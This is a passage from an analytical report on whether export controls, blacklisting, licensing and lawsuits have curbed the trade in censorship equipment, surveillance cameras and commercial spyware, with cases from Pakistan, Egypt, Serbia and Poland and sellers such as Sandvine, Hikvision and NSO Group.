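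Niagara's equipment was in Pakistan before Geedge arrived, so a ban on new sales would not have kept the equipment out of the new system. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* reports that Niagara says it often does not know who its end customers are. This is a common problem with components, which pass through distributors before reaching a government.

Amnesty found trade data showing that ELINC China had shipped H3C servers to a Pakistani firm, and similar servers appear in screenshots of the Pakistani system. ELINC is a subsidiary of the state-owned China Electronics Corporation. The first Trump administration had blacklisted another of the corporation's subsidiaries, CEIEC, which had exported filtering technology to Venezuela, but this did not stop ELINC from supplying Pakistan.

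Pakistan also has a second system, which intercepts phone calls and text messages. The German company Utimaco and Datafusion, based in the United Arab Emirates, provided most of its technology. According to Amnesty, it can monitor more than four million people at a time, about 2 per cent of the population. Court records indicate that officials never obtained the warrants the law requires. Sandvine's departure did not affect this system, which continued to receive shipments until 2024.

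Most of the companies and governments involved have said little. Amnesty contacted 20 companies, but only Niagara and AppLogic answered its letters about the findings. Utimaco and Datafusion had answered earlier questions. Amnesty also wrote to nine government bodies. The German and Canadian export control offices acknowledged the letter without answering it, and the Pakistani government did not reply. The German government refused to tell its parliament about any export licences for the interception system. Amnesty has asked governments to review the licences they have issued, but as of late 2026 none appears to have announced a review or any measures against Geedge.

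### Egypt after the withdrawal

Pakistan replaced Sandvine before the Entity List decision, so its case is not evidence of whether the listing worked. Egypt is a better test because it was the reason for the listing. In January 2026 AppLogic Networks announced that it had completed the withdrawal from the remaining countries, of which there were more than 20.

The groups behind the February 2026 letter reported that Egypt was still blocking at least 630 websites. They asked for documents confirming the exit and an account of any Sandvine equipment left in the country. AppLogic Networks (2026) replied eight days later that the company had left its Egyptian government customers by 31 March 2025, as promised, and that neither it nor Sandvine still did business or owned hardware in Egypt.

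Customers normally own the equipment they buy, so Sandvine's machines may still be running. AppLogic said in its reply that customers can use blocking and redirection only with a specific licence. If those licences expire and the features then stop working, the exit may have disabled the old filters. The company did not say whether this happens, and it provided none of the documents the groups had requested. It did say that Sandvine reports to the US government on its commitments, so American officials may know more than the public does.

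The continued blocking is weak evidence that Sandvine's equipment is still in use. Egypt could be filtering with another supplier's product, or the phone companies could be blocking a fixed list of sites without specialised equipment. The letter also cites the blocking of Zawia3, an independent news site based in Brussels, as a sign that censorship continued after the company's announcement, but Egypt blocked that site on 20 February 2025, more than five weeks before service to the government was due to end. A block that began after that date would be stronger evidence, as would a test showing which company's equipment produces the blocking. Researchers can sometimes identify the equipment because different filters interfere with connections in recognisable ways.

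### The four links in this case

The evidence is strongest for the first link, that the listing harmed the seller. Within eight months, Sandvine had new owners, a departing chief executive and a plan to leave 56 countries. It is unclear how much of this the listing caused, because the company had already left Belarus and Pakistan under public pressure. But the listing was very likely a cause of the larger withdrawal, given the timing of the overhaul and the company's account of consulting the Commerce and State departments.

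Sandvine says it stopped serving its former customers, and the US government accepted its reforms. This reduced Sandvine's sales, but in Pakistan, Geedge more than replaced the lost supply. No comparable leak or shipping record has shown who, if anyone, took Sandvine's place in Egypt or in most of the other countries it left.

Pakistan's filtering capability, the third link, increased after Sandvine withdrew, although much of the increase might have come even if Sandvine had stayed, because Geedge was already selling abroad. It is unclear whether Egypt's capability fell, and outside measurements may miss a change. Sheffey and colleagues extracted 6.9 million website names from the Geedge leak and compared them with the two lists researchers most often use to test for censorship. They identified roughly 319,000 censored names, 93.7 per cent of which were on neither list. Researchers who test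 Egypt's filter with these lists could therefore miss most of what it blocks, and most of any decline.

The leak may reduce Geedge's capability more than any sanction has so far. In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) carried out the first code analysis of a core firewall component used for national censorship. They expect it to help developers build tools that get around such filters. Those tools would work against Geedge's product in several countries until the company changed its software.

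There is no sign that repression, the fourth link, fell in Pakistan. One journalist told Amnesty that officials questioned people he had called after he published a story about corruption, and that he now goes months without speaking to his family. *Authorities' surveillance capabilities, including online*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), cites journalists who reported attempts to hack their email, WhatsApp and X accounts. Phone interception and hacking could explain these experiences without the national filter. Even shutting down Geedge's system completely might therefore have changed little for these journalists, though it would have reopened blocked websites to everyone else.

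One objection to Sandvine's withdrawal is that it removed the only supplier with some reason to restrain its customers. Sandvine could end a licence over misuse, as it did in Belarus, and campaigners could put pressure on its owners and the governments that regulated it. Geedge is unlikely to drop a customer for censoring the press. But Sandvine concluded that its legal and technical steps against misuse were not enough, so staying would probably not have protected readers in Pakistan or Egypt much. The case for leaving is stronger where no Chinese supplier is ready to take over or the buyer cannot afford one.

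## Blacklisting Hikvision and Dahua, and licensing surveillance exports

The US Entity List restricts what a company can buy. Within eight months of being added to it, Sandvine had promised to leave dozens of countries. Hikvision and Dahua, the two largest Chinese makers of surveillance cameras, have been on the list since October 2019 and still sell around the world. European governments mostly restrict sales instead, by requiring a licence each time a company exports certain surveillance products.

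### What the Entity List forbids

American suppliers needed a Commerce Department licence to sell to Sandvine. The same rule applies to foreign companies that resell American goods, software or technology, and to transfers inside China. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, explain that officials apply the requirement to every item the export rules cover, and that they presume refusal for most Chinese firms. Some entries also restrict products made abroad with American technology.

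The list does not forbid Hikvision to sell cameras to a foreign police force, just as it did not forbid Sandvine's sales to Egypt. It would reduce Hikvision's sales only if a shortage of American parts made the cameras worse or more expensive and customers stopped buying them. Hikvision can avoid this by stockpiling parts, finding other suppliers or accepting a lower profit.

The Entity List began with four firms in 1997 and now has 3,313, about a third of them Chinese. Before 2018 the Commerce Department never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year, but since then it has added an average of 140 a year.

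In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, including eight companies, among them Hikvision, Dahua and the facial recognition firms Megvii, SenseTime and YITU. The department said they were implicated in the repression, mass detention and high-tech surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The official reason was about policing inside China, so any fall in camera sales to other countries would have been a side effect.

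### Hikvision and Dahua abroad

Hikvision's accounts show no such fall in recent years. The table gives its results in billions of yuan, and the foreign sales cover only its main security business.

| Year | Total revenue | Main-business sales abroad | Share of total revenue | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89.3 | 24.0 | 26.8% | 14.1 |
| 2024 | 92.5 | 26.0 | 28.1% | 12.0 |
| 2025 | 92.5 | 27.2 | 29.4% | 14.2 |

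The totals and profits come from Hikvision's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The trade publication SecurityInformed (2025) reported the foreign sales for 2024 and their growth of 8.39 per cent, which together give the 2023 figure. The 2025 foreign sales figure comes from a Hikvision results announcement (2026), which also describes sustained growth in emerging markets.

Foreign sales grew by about 4.7 per cent in 2025, enough to offset a fall of about 1.2 billion yuan in the rest of the company's revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, total revenue rose by 11.78 per cent.

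Hikvision's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) announced that foreign sales and "innovative businesses" together had overtaken the main business in China for the first time. The innovative businesses, which include robots and thermal imaging, sell both in China and abroad. The combined figure therefore does not show that Hikvision now sells more abroad than at home, and the table understates its total foreign sales.

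The figures, which begin in 2023, show that the listing did not push Hikvision out of foreign markets. They can't show what the company lost in the first years after the listing, and it might have grown faster otherwise. Not all sales in emerging markets are to governments, since shops, schools and factories buy the same cameras.

Hikvision's resilience may be partly due to its control by China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned conglomerate, which may make customers and lenders less worried about an American blacklist. Direct subsidies seem less important. Hikvision's 2025 accounts list 638 million yuan in one-off government subsidies, about 4.5 per cent of net profit, although this excludes subsidies that the company treats as part of its normal business.

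Dahua is about a third of Hikvision's size. Quartr's *Zhejiang Dahua Technology Co. (002236) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) reports that Dahua's revenue rose 1.75 per cent in 2025 to 32.74 billion yuan. Net profit rose 32.77 per cent after falling 60.53 per cent the year before. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue grew 10.33 per cent. These totals do not separate foreign from Chinese sales, but Dahua (2025) reports opening a service centre for the Asia-Pacific region and a regional hub in Hungary that covers Central and Eastern Europe, the Nordic countries and Turkey. These openings suggest that Dahua does not expect to lose its foreign customers.

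### What happened to the average listed firm

Albertson and his co-authors found much larger losses among blacklisted Chinese firms in general. They work at MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, and they describe their study as the first to measure how blacklisting affects the finances of both public and private Chinese firms.

They searched Orbis, a database of company finances, for the accounts of 1,227 listed firms with addresses in China. They found some financial data for 660 of them, but enough to analyse for only 149, about one in eight of the original 1,227. The accounts cover 2012 to 2024.

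The firms joined the list in different years, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each year of listing, g, in each later year, t:

ATT(g, t) = E[Y_it(1) − Y_it(0) | G_i = g]

Here G_i is the year firm i joined the list, Y_it(1) is an outcome such as the firm's revenue in year t, and Y_it(0) is what that outcome would have been without the listing. The researchers estimated Y_it(0) by difference-in-differences, as Carter and Carter did in some of their tests. They used the year before listing as the baseline and compared listed firms with firms that were not on the list by year t, giving more weight to those that had resembled the listed firms beforehand. They then averaged the effects over all the years of listing.

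| Outcome | Average change over the five years after listing |
|---|---|
| Intangible assets, such as patents and licensing rights | −61% |
| Revenue | −58% |
| Cash | −51% |
| Cost of goods sold | −44% |
| Current liabilities | −42% |
| Total assets | −36% |
| Employees | −33% |
| Profit, solvency ratio and current ratio | No statistically significant change |

After one year, revenue was 35 per cent lower and employment 17 per cent lower, and after five years the gaps had grown to 82 and 64 per cent. The five-year figures come only from firms listed before 2020, when listings were much rarer. The two groups had followed similar trends before the listings, which suggests that the listed firms were not already in decline.

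It is surprising that a rule about a firm's purchases cut its sales so much. Albertson and colleagues suggest that firms made worse products without American parts, that customers avoided a company they now saw as risky, or that firms could not make enough to fill their orders. They cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. They also could not see whether firms set up new companies to get around the list. If a group moved its contracts to an unlisted sister company, the listed company's revenue would fall even if the group sold as much as before.

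The study concludes, on weak evidence, that listing does not on average force firms out of business. The solvency ratio, which measures how well a firm can cover its debts, did not change, but the sample includes only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing, so any that closed within a year or two would be missing. The researchers acknowledge this, and Orbis does not let them distinguish firms that closed from firms that stopped publishing accounts. The profit result is also weak evidence of financial health, because the study uses the logarithm of profit, which is undefined for losses.

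The results may not apply to Hikvision. The average listed firm in the sample had 637 employees and revenue of about 700 million yuan before listing. Given the average and spread of revenue that the study reports, no firm in the sample could have had revenue above about 15 billion yuan in any year before its listing, unless the researchers capped very large values. Hikvision's revenue was well above that by 2019. The study also doesn't report separate results for surveillance companies, and the list includes chip makers and companies that work for the Chinese military.

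### Results by industry

Results by industry are more relevant here, because camera makers are electronics companies. Each industry had few firms, so the researchers used a second method. They paired each listed firm with an unlisted one from the same industry that had similar revenue, assets and profit, repeated this many times with different partners, and averaged the results over the first three years after listing.

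Revenue fell in every industry, and fastest in electronics and computers. Only computer firms cut staff sharply within a year, roughly in proportion to their lost sales. Electronics firms kept more workers for each yuan of revenue, and their costs rose. Neither electronics nor computer firms had a significant change in total assets, intangible assets or current liabilities, so most of the overall fall in those measures came from other industries. Albertson and colleagues suggest that state support, easier credit or strategic importance may have protected some of the firms most exposed to the list.

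### More research and new suppliers

Other researchers have found that Chinese firms adapt. Albertson and his co-authors cite four studies, by Shen, Anwar, He, Hu and their colleagues, that found more innovation, higher research intensity or more patents after blacklisting. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that firms exposed to a 2007 American rule, which restricted exports to China with possible military uses, raised their research spending by roughly half.

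Falling revenue could explain these findings. Research intensity is usually research spending as a share of sales, so it rises if sales fall and the research budget stays the same. More spending or more patents would be better evidence that firms were replacing American technology. There is a hint of this in the MITRE study, where intangible assets partly recovered in the fourth and fifth years after listing. The researchers think new patents may be the reason.

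A study by Crosignani and colleagues (2025) for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that after a customer was blacklisted, American suppliers tended to stop exporting to Chinese companies altogether, and lost market value, profit and staff. Chinese companies found new suppliers in China and other countries, which offset the loss of the American ones. Albertson and his co-authors say their results challenge the idea that controls quickly become useless as supply chains adjust. The two studies measure different things, though, since a firm can replace its suppliers and still have fewer sales because customers are wary of the listing.

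Neither Hikvision's accounts nor the MITRE study tracks deliveries to foreign police, so the evidence on how the list affects surveillance exports is limited to the seller's finances.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Export licensing controls the sale itself. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 governments on exports of arms and dual-use goods, keeps a shared list of products that members should control. In 2013 they added "intrusion software" and systems for monitoring internet traffic, after researchers and campaigners had shown that security forces in North Africa and elsewhere were using European equipment against dissidents. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) calls the change an important first step but says it has done little to restrict sales. The arrangement is not legally binding, and each government decides whether and how to enforce it. China and Israel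 are not members.

Security companies, by contrast, said the wording on intrusion software was so broad that it would cover tools for testing a network's defences and stop researchers from telling foreign colleagues about newly found flaws. In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to apply the 2013 controls, but withdrew it after heavy criticism. The members exempted the reporting of flaws and the response to cyberattacks in 2017, and the United States did not adopt its version until 2021. The exemptions answered much of the complaint about research, but they did not address the rights groups' objection to sales to governments, which everyone agrees the rules cover.

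### The EU's 2021 regulation

The European Union made the Wassenaar list binding law, and its revised Dual-Use Regulation, which took effect in September 2021, went further. A company needs a licence from its national authority to export a listed surveillance product outside the EU, and the authority must consider the risk that the buyer will use the product for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Listed products include phone interception systems, internet monitoring systems, intrusion software and tools for extracting data from locked phones.

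The regulation also has a "catch-all" clause for surveillance products that are not on the list. These need a licence if they are, or may be, intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. This end-use control could apply to facial recognition and video surveillance, which the European Commission's guidelines of October 2024 mention as possible examples. The clause depends heavily on exporters to tell the authorities about risks they find, which Human Rights Watch points out is not in their interest. The guidelines ask exporters to look for warning signs but do not oblige them to.

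The definition leaves another gap because it covers only products "specially designed" for covert surveillance. The Swedish company MSAB sells tools that bypass a phone's passcode and copy its contents. Sweden's export authority told Human Rights Watch that such tools may fall outside the definition. Trade data show MSAB exporting them to India every year from 2023, although Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that Indian authorities used them against critics.

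Rights groups had expected such weaknesses. In Amnesty International's *New EU Dual Use Regulation agreement ‘a missed opportunity’* (2021), they welcomed parts of the agreement but said its human rights safeguards were too weak. The main legal objection is that authorities only have to "consider" the risk of abuse. An older EU agreement on arms exports tells governments to refuse a licence where there is a "clear risk" that the buyer will use the item for internal repression. The regulation mentions that agreement only as one of the things authorities must take into account.

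### Licences granted and refused

The European Commission publishes yearly counts of decisions on surveillance products. The figures for 2020, the last full year under the old rules, come from its *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2022), and those for 2023 and 2024 come from its 2026 report of the same title.

| Year | Licences granted | Licences refused | Refusals as a share of decisions |
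|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 39 | 32 | 45% |
| 2023 | 330 | 20 | 6% |
| 2024 | 293 | 13 | 4% |

The new rules may not have made approval as much easier as it first appears, because the 2020 figures count only three types of listed product, while the later ones cover more types and can include unlisted products. The later counts may therefore contain many routine sales that the earlier ones left out. Exporters may also have stopped applying for sales they expected authorities to refuse, which would lower the refusal rate even if the rules were working well. Comparing 2023 with 2024 is safer because the method was the same, and it shows little change.

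In 2024 companies made 320 licence applications, covering 71 destinations. Of these applications, 233 were for phone interception systems, 46 for communication monitoring software and 18 for intrusion software. The report doesn't include the value of the licences granted, so one licence could cover a single device or a national system.

Enforcement across all dual-use goods has grown. Authorities recorded 78 breaches and imposed 15 penalties in 2020. In 2024 they recorded 270 breaches, imposed 144 penalties and carried out 1,353 compliance audits. The report does not show how many of these involved surveillance products, and the audits check whether companies followed the rules, not what their customers did.

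### Azerbaijan and Rwanda

The published figures do not show which products went to which country. Human Rights Watch therefore asked the licensing authorities of all 27 member states for the data they had sent to the Commission. Seven supplied it, eight said they had reported no such exports, and 12 refused or did not answer. Those 12 included France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters.

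Even this partial data included sales to governments with a record of spying on critics. In 2022 Bulgaria licensed exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan, where researchers had already documented the authorities using such tools against journalists and activists. The Bulgarian ministry replied that it does not allow exports that conflict with its human rights commitments and has "zero tolerance for abuses". It declined to discuss the Azerbaijani licences, citing commercial secrecy.

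The data did not name the exporter. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026), published a month later, cites licensing records from 2018 to 2023 showing that Bulgaria approved exports by Circles, a company affiliated with the spyware maker NSO Group, to countries including Azerbaijan, Bahrain and Brazil. Circles did not respond to questions. The records do not show whom the buyers targeted with the equipment.

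Poland licensed interception systems for Rwanda in 2023. The ministry said that several agencies had examined the risk of human rights violations and "no such risk was identified". This is hard to reconcile with the Rwandan authorities' use of Pegasus spyware against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. The case is the clearest example of the weakness of a duty to consider risk, because Poland considered it and approved the sale anyway. Human Rights Watch does not know which Rwandan agency received the equipment.

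### The dispute over secrecy

Much of the disagreement between the Commission and its critics is about what licensing data the public may see. The regulation requires the annual report to include applications, and the decisions on them, by product, issuing country and destination. Under guidelines from January 2024, governments are to report products and destinations in separate tables, and to give decisions only as totals. Human Rights Watch argues that this defeats the purpose of the law, because nobody can tell which government received which type of equipment.

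The Commission says a combined table could reveal who the exporters are, because only a few companies export these products. It says the table could also undermine license refusals, presumably by showing exporters elsewhere that a buyer was still looking for a supplier. Human Rights Watch's *European Union Surveillance Technology Sold to Rights Violators* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that member states are "solely responsible" for licensing decisions. The Star's *Europe exports spyware to human rights abusers, watchdog says* (2026) quotes it as saying it "attaches great importance" to the issue.

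Human Rights Watch answers, correctly, that the law does not ask for company names. But the Commission's concern about identification has some basis, because in a country with one well-known maker of interception systems, a table showing the product and destination would nearly identify the seller. It is less clear why a company's wish for privacy should outweigh the public's interest in knowing that Azerbaijan received its product. The parliament's lead negotiator on the regulation said in 2021 that the transparency rules were meant to help journalists and campaigners find problematic companies.

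The European Commission has been slow to publish even the limited figures. Its *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the first annual report under the new rules, appeared more than three years after they took effect and covered licences from 2022. From 2026, the Commission must also evaluate how the regulation is working, which could produce the first official assessment of whether the human rights provisions affect decisions.

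An evaluation needs to track what buyers do after a refusal as well as count refusals. National authorities share information about refusals, which makes it harder for a buyer turned down in one EU country to get the same product from another, but the system does not cover China or Israel. The Commission doesn't name the buyers behind the 13 refusals in 2024, so outside researchers cannot check whether they went without the equipment or bought it elsewhere.

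## Commercial spyware and the measures taken against its sellers

Governments and courts have tried more kinds of control on commercial spyware than on any other product in this trade. Since 2021 the United States has blacklisted sellers, limited what its own agencies may buy, refused visas and frozen assets. A US court has ordered the best-known seller to stay off WhatsApp, and 27 governments have signed a code of practice. If combining several measures can reduce abuse, the reduction should be easiest to see with spyware.

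### How Pegasus gets into a phone

NSO Group sells its spyware, Pegasus, to governments. In a one-click attack, the victim has to tap a malicious link. In a zero-click attack, the phone automatically processes something it receives, such as an iMessage, and a flaw in that processing lets the attacker take control without the owner seeing anything. The attacker can then read notes and encrypted messages, view pictures, and turn on the microphone and camera, according to Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026).

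Since 2016, Citizen Lab has tracked the traces that Pegasus leaves on phones. That year it found an attempt to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a democracy activist in the United Arab Emirates. Many of the people whose phones it examines come forward because Apple has warned them of an attack, though the warning doesn't name the spyware or the government behind it. Laboratories can find spyware only on phones that someone brings them, so the number of confirmed cases is a minimum, and it can rise simply because more people have their phones checked.

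### Serbia

Some of the best recent evidence comes from Serbia. Student-led protests have challenged President Aleksandar Vučić's government since a railway station canopy collapsed in Novi Sad in November 2024, killing at least 15 people. In September 2026 the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, reported that spyware had targeted 14 people, including a member of parliament. Two more cases became public in October, days before parliamentary elections.

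| Target | Finding | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| A student activist | Pegasus, by a zero-click attack between December 2025 and January 2026 | Citizen Lab |
| Two devices, at least one a student's | A new version of NoviSpy, apparently a Serbian product | Amnesty International |
| Eleven other people | A warning from Apple | Nobody has identified the spyware |
| Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade, who backed the protests | Pegasus, by a zero-click attack in 2026 | Citizen Lab |
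| Rade Bajić, a prosecutor in a corruption case against officials | A warning from Apple | Nobody has identified the spyware |

The student, Jelena Kontić, soon identified herself publicly. According to European Western Balkans' *Surveillance scandal in Serbia* (2026), she thought she had probably been targeted for her part in the movement's campaign to send students to every village. Bajić told Otto that his work on the corruption case was the only reason for the attack (*Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom*, 2026).

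Investigators can usually tell which spyware was on a phone but not which customer put it there. For Pegasus in Serbia, the choice of victims is the main evidence against the government. The evidence on NoviSpy is stronger, because one infection followed a police interview in which officers took a student's phone. Investigators found NoviSpy on the other device after a pro-government outlet published private messages from it. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports these details, along with the position of NSO, the maker of Pegasus, that its product is for use against terrorism and crime and that it stops any abuse it discovers.

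Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) reports an attempt to infect journalists with Pegasus, the third time in two years that the organisation had found the spyware used against Serbian civil society.

### Poland

Poland's Law and Justice party, which governed until 2023, used Pegasus against its opponents. Citizen Lab found traces of it on the phones of Roman Giertych, a lawyer for opposition politicians, and Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the opposition's 2019 election campaign. During that campaign, state television broadcast doctored versions of messages taken from Brejza's phone. This is a rare case with evidence for every step from infection to political harm.

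On 1 December 2026, Polish prosecutors announced charges against nine people over the use of Pegasus, according to *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026). The justice minister says a former national prosecutor asked for Giertych to be put under surveillance and received weekly reports on his private conversations, including some covered by attorney-client privilege. The minister is a political opponent of the accused, so his account needs to be tested in court. Poland, like Costa Rica in Carter and Carter's study, has institutions that can investigate a government's misuse of data, but the Polish investigation sped up only after voters had removed the party responsible.

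Donald Tusk, the prime minister and one of the people targeted, also said that NSO had "full access" to what Polish agencies collected. NSO has long denied having any access and did not respond to questions about his statement. Amnesty's analysis of NSO's internal documents found that the company runs the servers that deliver Pegasus and monitors its customers' systems. This partly supports Tusk's claim but doesn't prove that NSO's staff read Polish intercepts.

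Pegasus depends on NSO's servers and on a supply of newly discovered flaws to replace those that Apple and Google fix, whereas a camera keeps working after its maker leaves. Shutting down a spyware company should therefore reduce its customers' capability much faster than a measure against a camera maker would.

### Sellers and licences

The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) is the most detailed map of the industry. It lists 561 companies, investors and individuals in 46 countries between 1992 and 2024, with the largest concentrations in Israel, India and Italy. The fullest source on buyers is an inventory that Feldstein and Brian Kot compiled for the Carnegie Endowment. They found that at least 74 governments bought spyware or tools for extracting data from phones between 2011 and 2023, and that 56 of them bought from firms based in Israel or connected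 to it.

Most of this trade was legal. Israel's defence ministry has to approve NSO's exports, and European companies need licences under the EU's dual-use rules. Bulgaria still approved sales to Azerbaijan by Circles, an NSO affiliate. The American measures therefore targeted companies whose own governments had authorised their sales.

### The 2021 blacklisting of NSO and Candiru

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department added NSO and a smaller Israeli seller, Candiru, to its Entity List, as Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reported.

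The best evidence of an effect on sales comes from Israel and NSO. Calcalist reported later that month that Israel's defence ministry had cut the number of countries where companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. NSO reported 60 customers in 45 countries in 2021 and 56 customers in 31 countries in 2023. Nobody outside the company has audited its figures, but they are consistent with a cut in permitted countries. The listing may not have been the main cause, because Israel was already under pressure from its allies and an international group of news organisations had published a major investigation of Pegasus in July 2021.

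Shrinking the market did not protect people in Serbia from Pegasus, although Serbia was not among the 37 countries Calcalist listed. The Serbian customer may have bought the spyware before the change or received an exception.

The listing also made NSO harder to sell. The American military contractor L3Harris held talks about buying it, with backing from the US Defense Department, but abandoned the effort, according to a New York Times report cited by Asia Times. Both blacklisted companies then tried to get off the list. Candiru employed a Washington law firm to seek its removal between 2021 and 2024, according to lobbying records described by Tech Policy Press, which suggests the listing was hurting its business.

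### The 2023 order on government purchases

In March 2023 President Biden ordered federal agencies not to use commercial spyware that posed a serious security risk to the United States or a serious risk of misuse by foreign governments. The order was meant to close the large American market to the worst sellers and so give them a reason to vet their customers. It does not apply to other governments' purchases, and it allows agencies to use products that pose neither of these risks.

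Paragon, an Israeli company that sells the spyware Graphite, was well placed to benefit because it presented itself as more careful than NSO. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $2 million contract with it in September 2024. The government paused the contract within weeks to check whether it complied with the order, and the Trump administration let it resume at the end of August 2025.

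Meanwhile, researchers had found Graphite on the phones of people in Italy who were not criminals. Graham and colleagues report that the Italian government used it against human rights defenders and other members of civil society. Paragon ended its contracts with Italian customers. The order, which had seemed to favour Paragon, had delayed one American contract by less than a year.

### Visa bans and financial sanctions

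In February 2024 the State Department announced that it would refuse visas to people involved in the misuse of spyware. It does not publish their names, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone changed jobs or dropped a customer as a result.

The Treasury's sanctions were tougher than the Entity List because they froze the assets of the people and companies named and barred Americans from dealing with them. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned Tal Dilian, the founder of Intellexa, an associate of his, and five related companies. Intellexa is a group of companies in several European countries that sells spyware called Predator. The Treasury sanctioned more people and another company that September.

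These sanctions are the only measure for which there is an outside measurement of use soon afterwards. The security company Recorded Future tracks the servers through which customers operate Predator. It saw activity fall after the sanctions and a series of public exposures of Intellexa, but by September 2024 customers were using new servers, and in 2025 it identified a probable new customer in Mozambique. The sanctions and the exposures came too close together to separate their effects. The fall may also have been smaller than it looked, if customers moved to servers that were harder to find.

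The United States has since reversed part of this measure. In December 2025 it lifted sanctions on three executives linked to Intellexa, but not on Dilian. Villpress' *NSO Group’s 2025 Transparency Report Draws Criticism* describes the decision as a signal that encouraged the industry. A US official told Reuters that the three were removed because they had applied and shown that they had separated themselves from the group. If that is correct, the sanctions changed those three people's behaviour.

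### The WhatsApp lawsuit

In May 2019, NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices, and WhatsApp sued that October. *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled in December 2024 that NSO had broken American computer crime law and WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages (Rijo, 2026).

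Hamilton reduced the punitive damages in October 2025 to nine times the compensation:

9 × $444,719 = $4,002,471

Including compensation, NSO owed about $4.4 million, or roughly $3,200 per device. That is unlikely to deter a company whose contracts can each be worth millions of dollars.

The injunction she issued with that ruling could have cost NSO much more. It bars the company from developing or selling any technology that interacts with WhatsApp and from creating accounts there, and it orders NSO to destroy the code it already has. NSO had argued that such a ban could put it out of business, but it was still operating a year after the ruling.

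In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. An investigator at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, had found 23 new accounts with technical features that Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp had also blocked messages with malicious links. The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) describes these messages as similar to earlier one-click attacks. WhatsApp would not tell the court exactly how it had traced the accounts to NSO, because those details would help NSO avoid detection.

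Hamilton refused the request on 16 October. She found that WhatsApp had not supplied the "clear and convincing evidence" that contempt requires, but she did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, quotes her view that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, said that requiring such disclosure would bring "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Her concern has some basis, since Apple dropped its case against NSO in 2024 rather than risk exposing security information. But a judge can't punish a company on its opponent's word alone. Courts can keep evidence from the public, though NSO's lawyers would normally still expect to see it.

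The injunction also covers only one app. The attack on Kontić's phone, which began about two months after Hamilton issued the injunction, came through iMessage and so did not violate it.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree on rules for hacking tools that companies sell to governments. Its voluntary code of practice for states, published in April 2025, recommends that governments control exports, use such tools lawfully and consider a seller's record before buying. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports 27 participating states. Israel was not among the first signatories.

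No government appears to have published figures that would show whether its buying has changed since it signed. Countries that support such norms can also remain in the trade. Japan had signed an earlier American-led statement against the misuse of spyware, and in 2024 a Japanese company, Sompo Cyber Security, became a partner of the surveillance company Cognyte. The partnership did not breach the statement, which opposes misuse rather than all sales.

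### New owners, new names and middlemen

The sellers under the most pressure survived, and three of them now have American investors. The private equity firm AE Industrial Partners bought Paragon in late 2024, and another American firm, Integrity Partners, invested in Candiru in early 2025. In 2025 a consortium led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds bought NSO for an undisclosed price, according to TechSpot. David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel and once President Trump's bankruptcy lawyer, became NSO's executive chairman that November. *Ex-US ambassador targets Biden blacklist in first day as NSO president* (Kahana, 2025) reported that he immediately set out to end the company's blacklisting. Sandvine had been removed from the Entity List after leaving dozens of countries, whereas NSO has focused on new owners and lobbying. NSO was still on the list in June 2026.

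The Entity List does not forbid Americans to invest in a listed company, so the investment in Candiru is better described as a gap in the rule than as an enforcement gap, the term Graham and colleagues use. Financial sanctions like those on Intellexa would have blocked the investment.

American ownership could in principle make spyware companies behave better, since the owners can face lawsuits and congressional hearings at home. It also gives the American government influence over companies that it once could only blacklist. But it gives American investors a reason to lobby against restrictions, and Graham and colleagues note that their investment has gone to companies with some of the worst records.

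Their data show that the number of American investors in spyware companies rose from 11 to 31 in one year. The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* adds that Israel has 26 and Italy 12. These counts do not show how much money the investors put in. The growth of the whole market is less certain. Of the 130 entries new to the dataset, only 43 began operating in 2024, and the researchers had not found the other 87 before. They also assumed that a company was still active unless they found evidence that it had closed, so the dataset is good at detecting new sellers but poor at detecting those that sanctions or lawsuits drove out of business.

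Spyware sellers often change their names, but not always in response to sanctions. Candiru has registered under several names and adopted its current one, Saito Tech, in 2020, a year before it was blacklisted. Hacking Team became Memento Labs after a leak of its files ruined its reputation.

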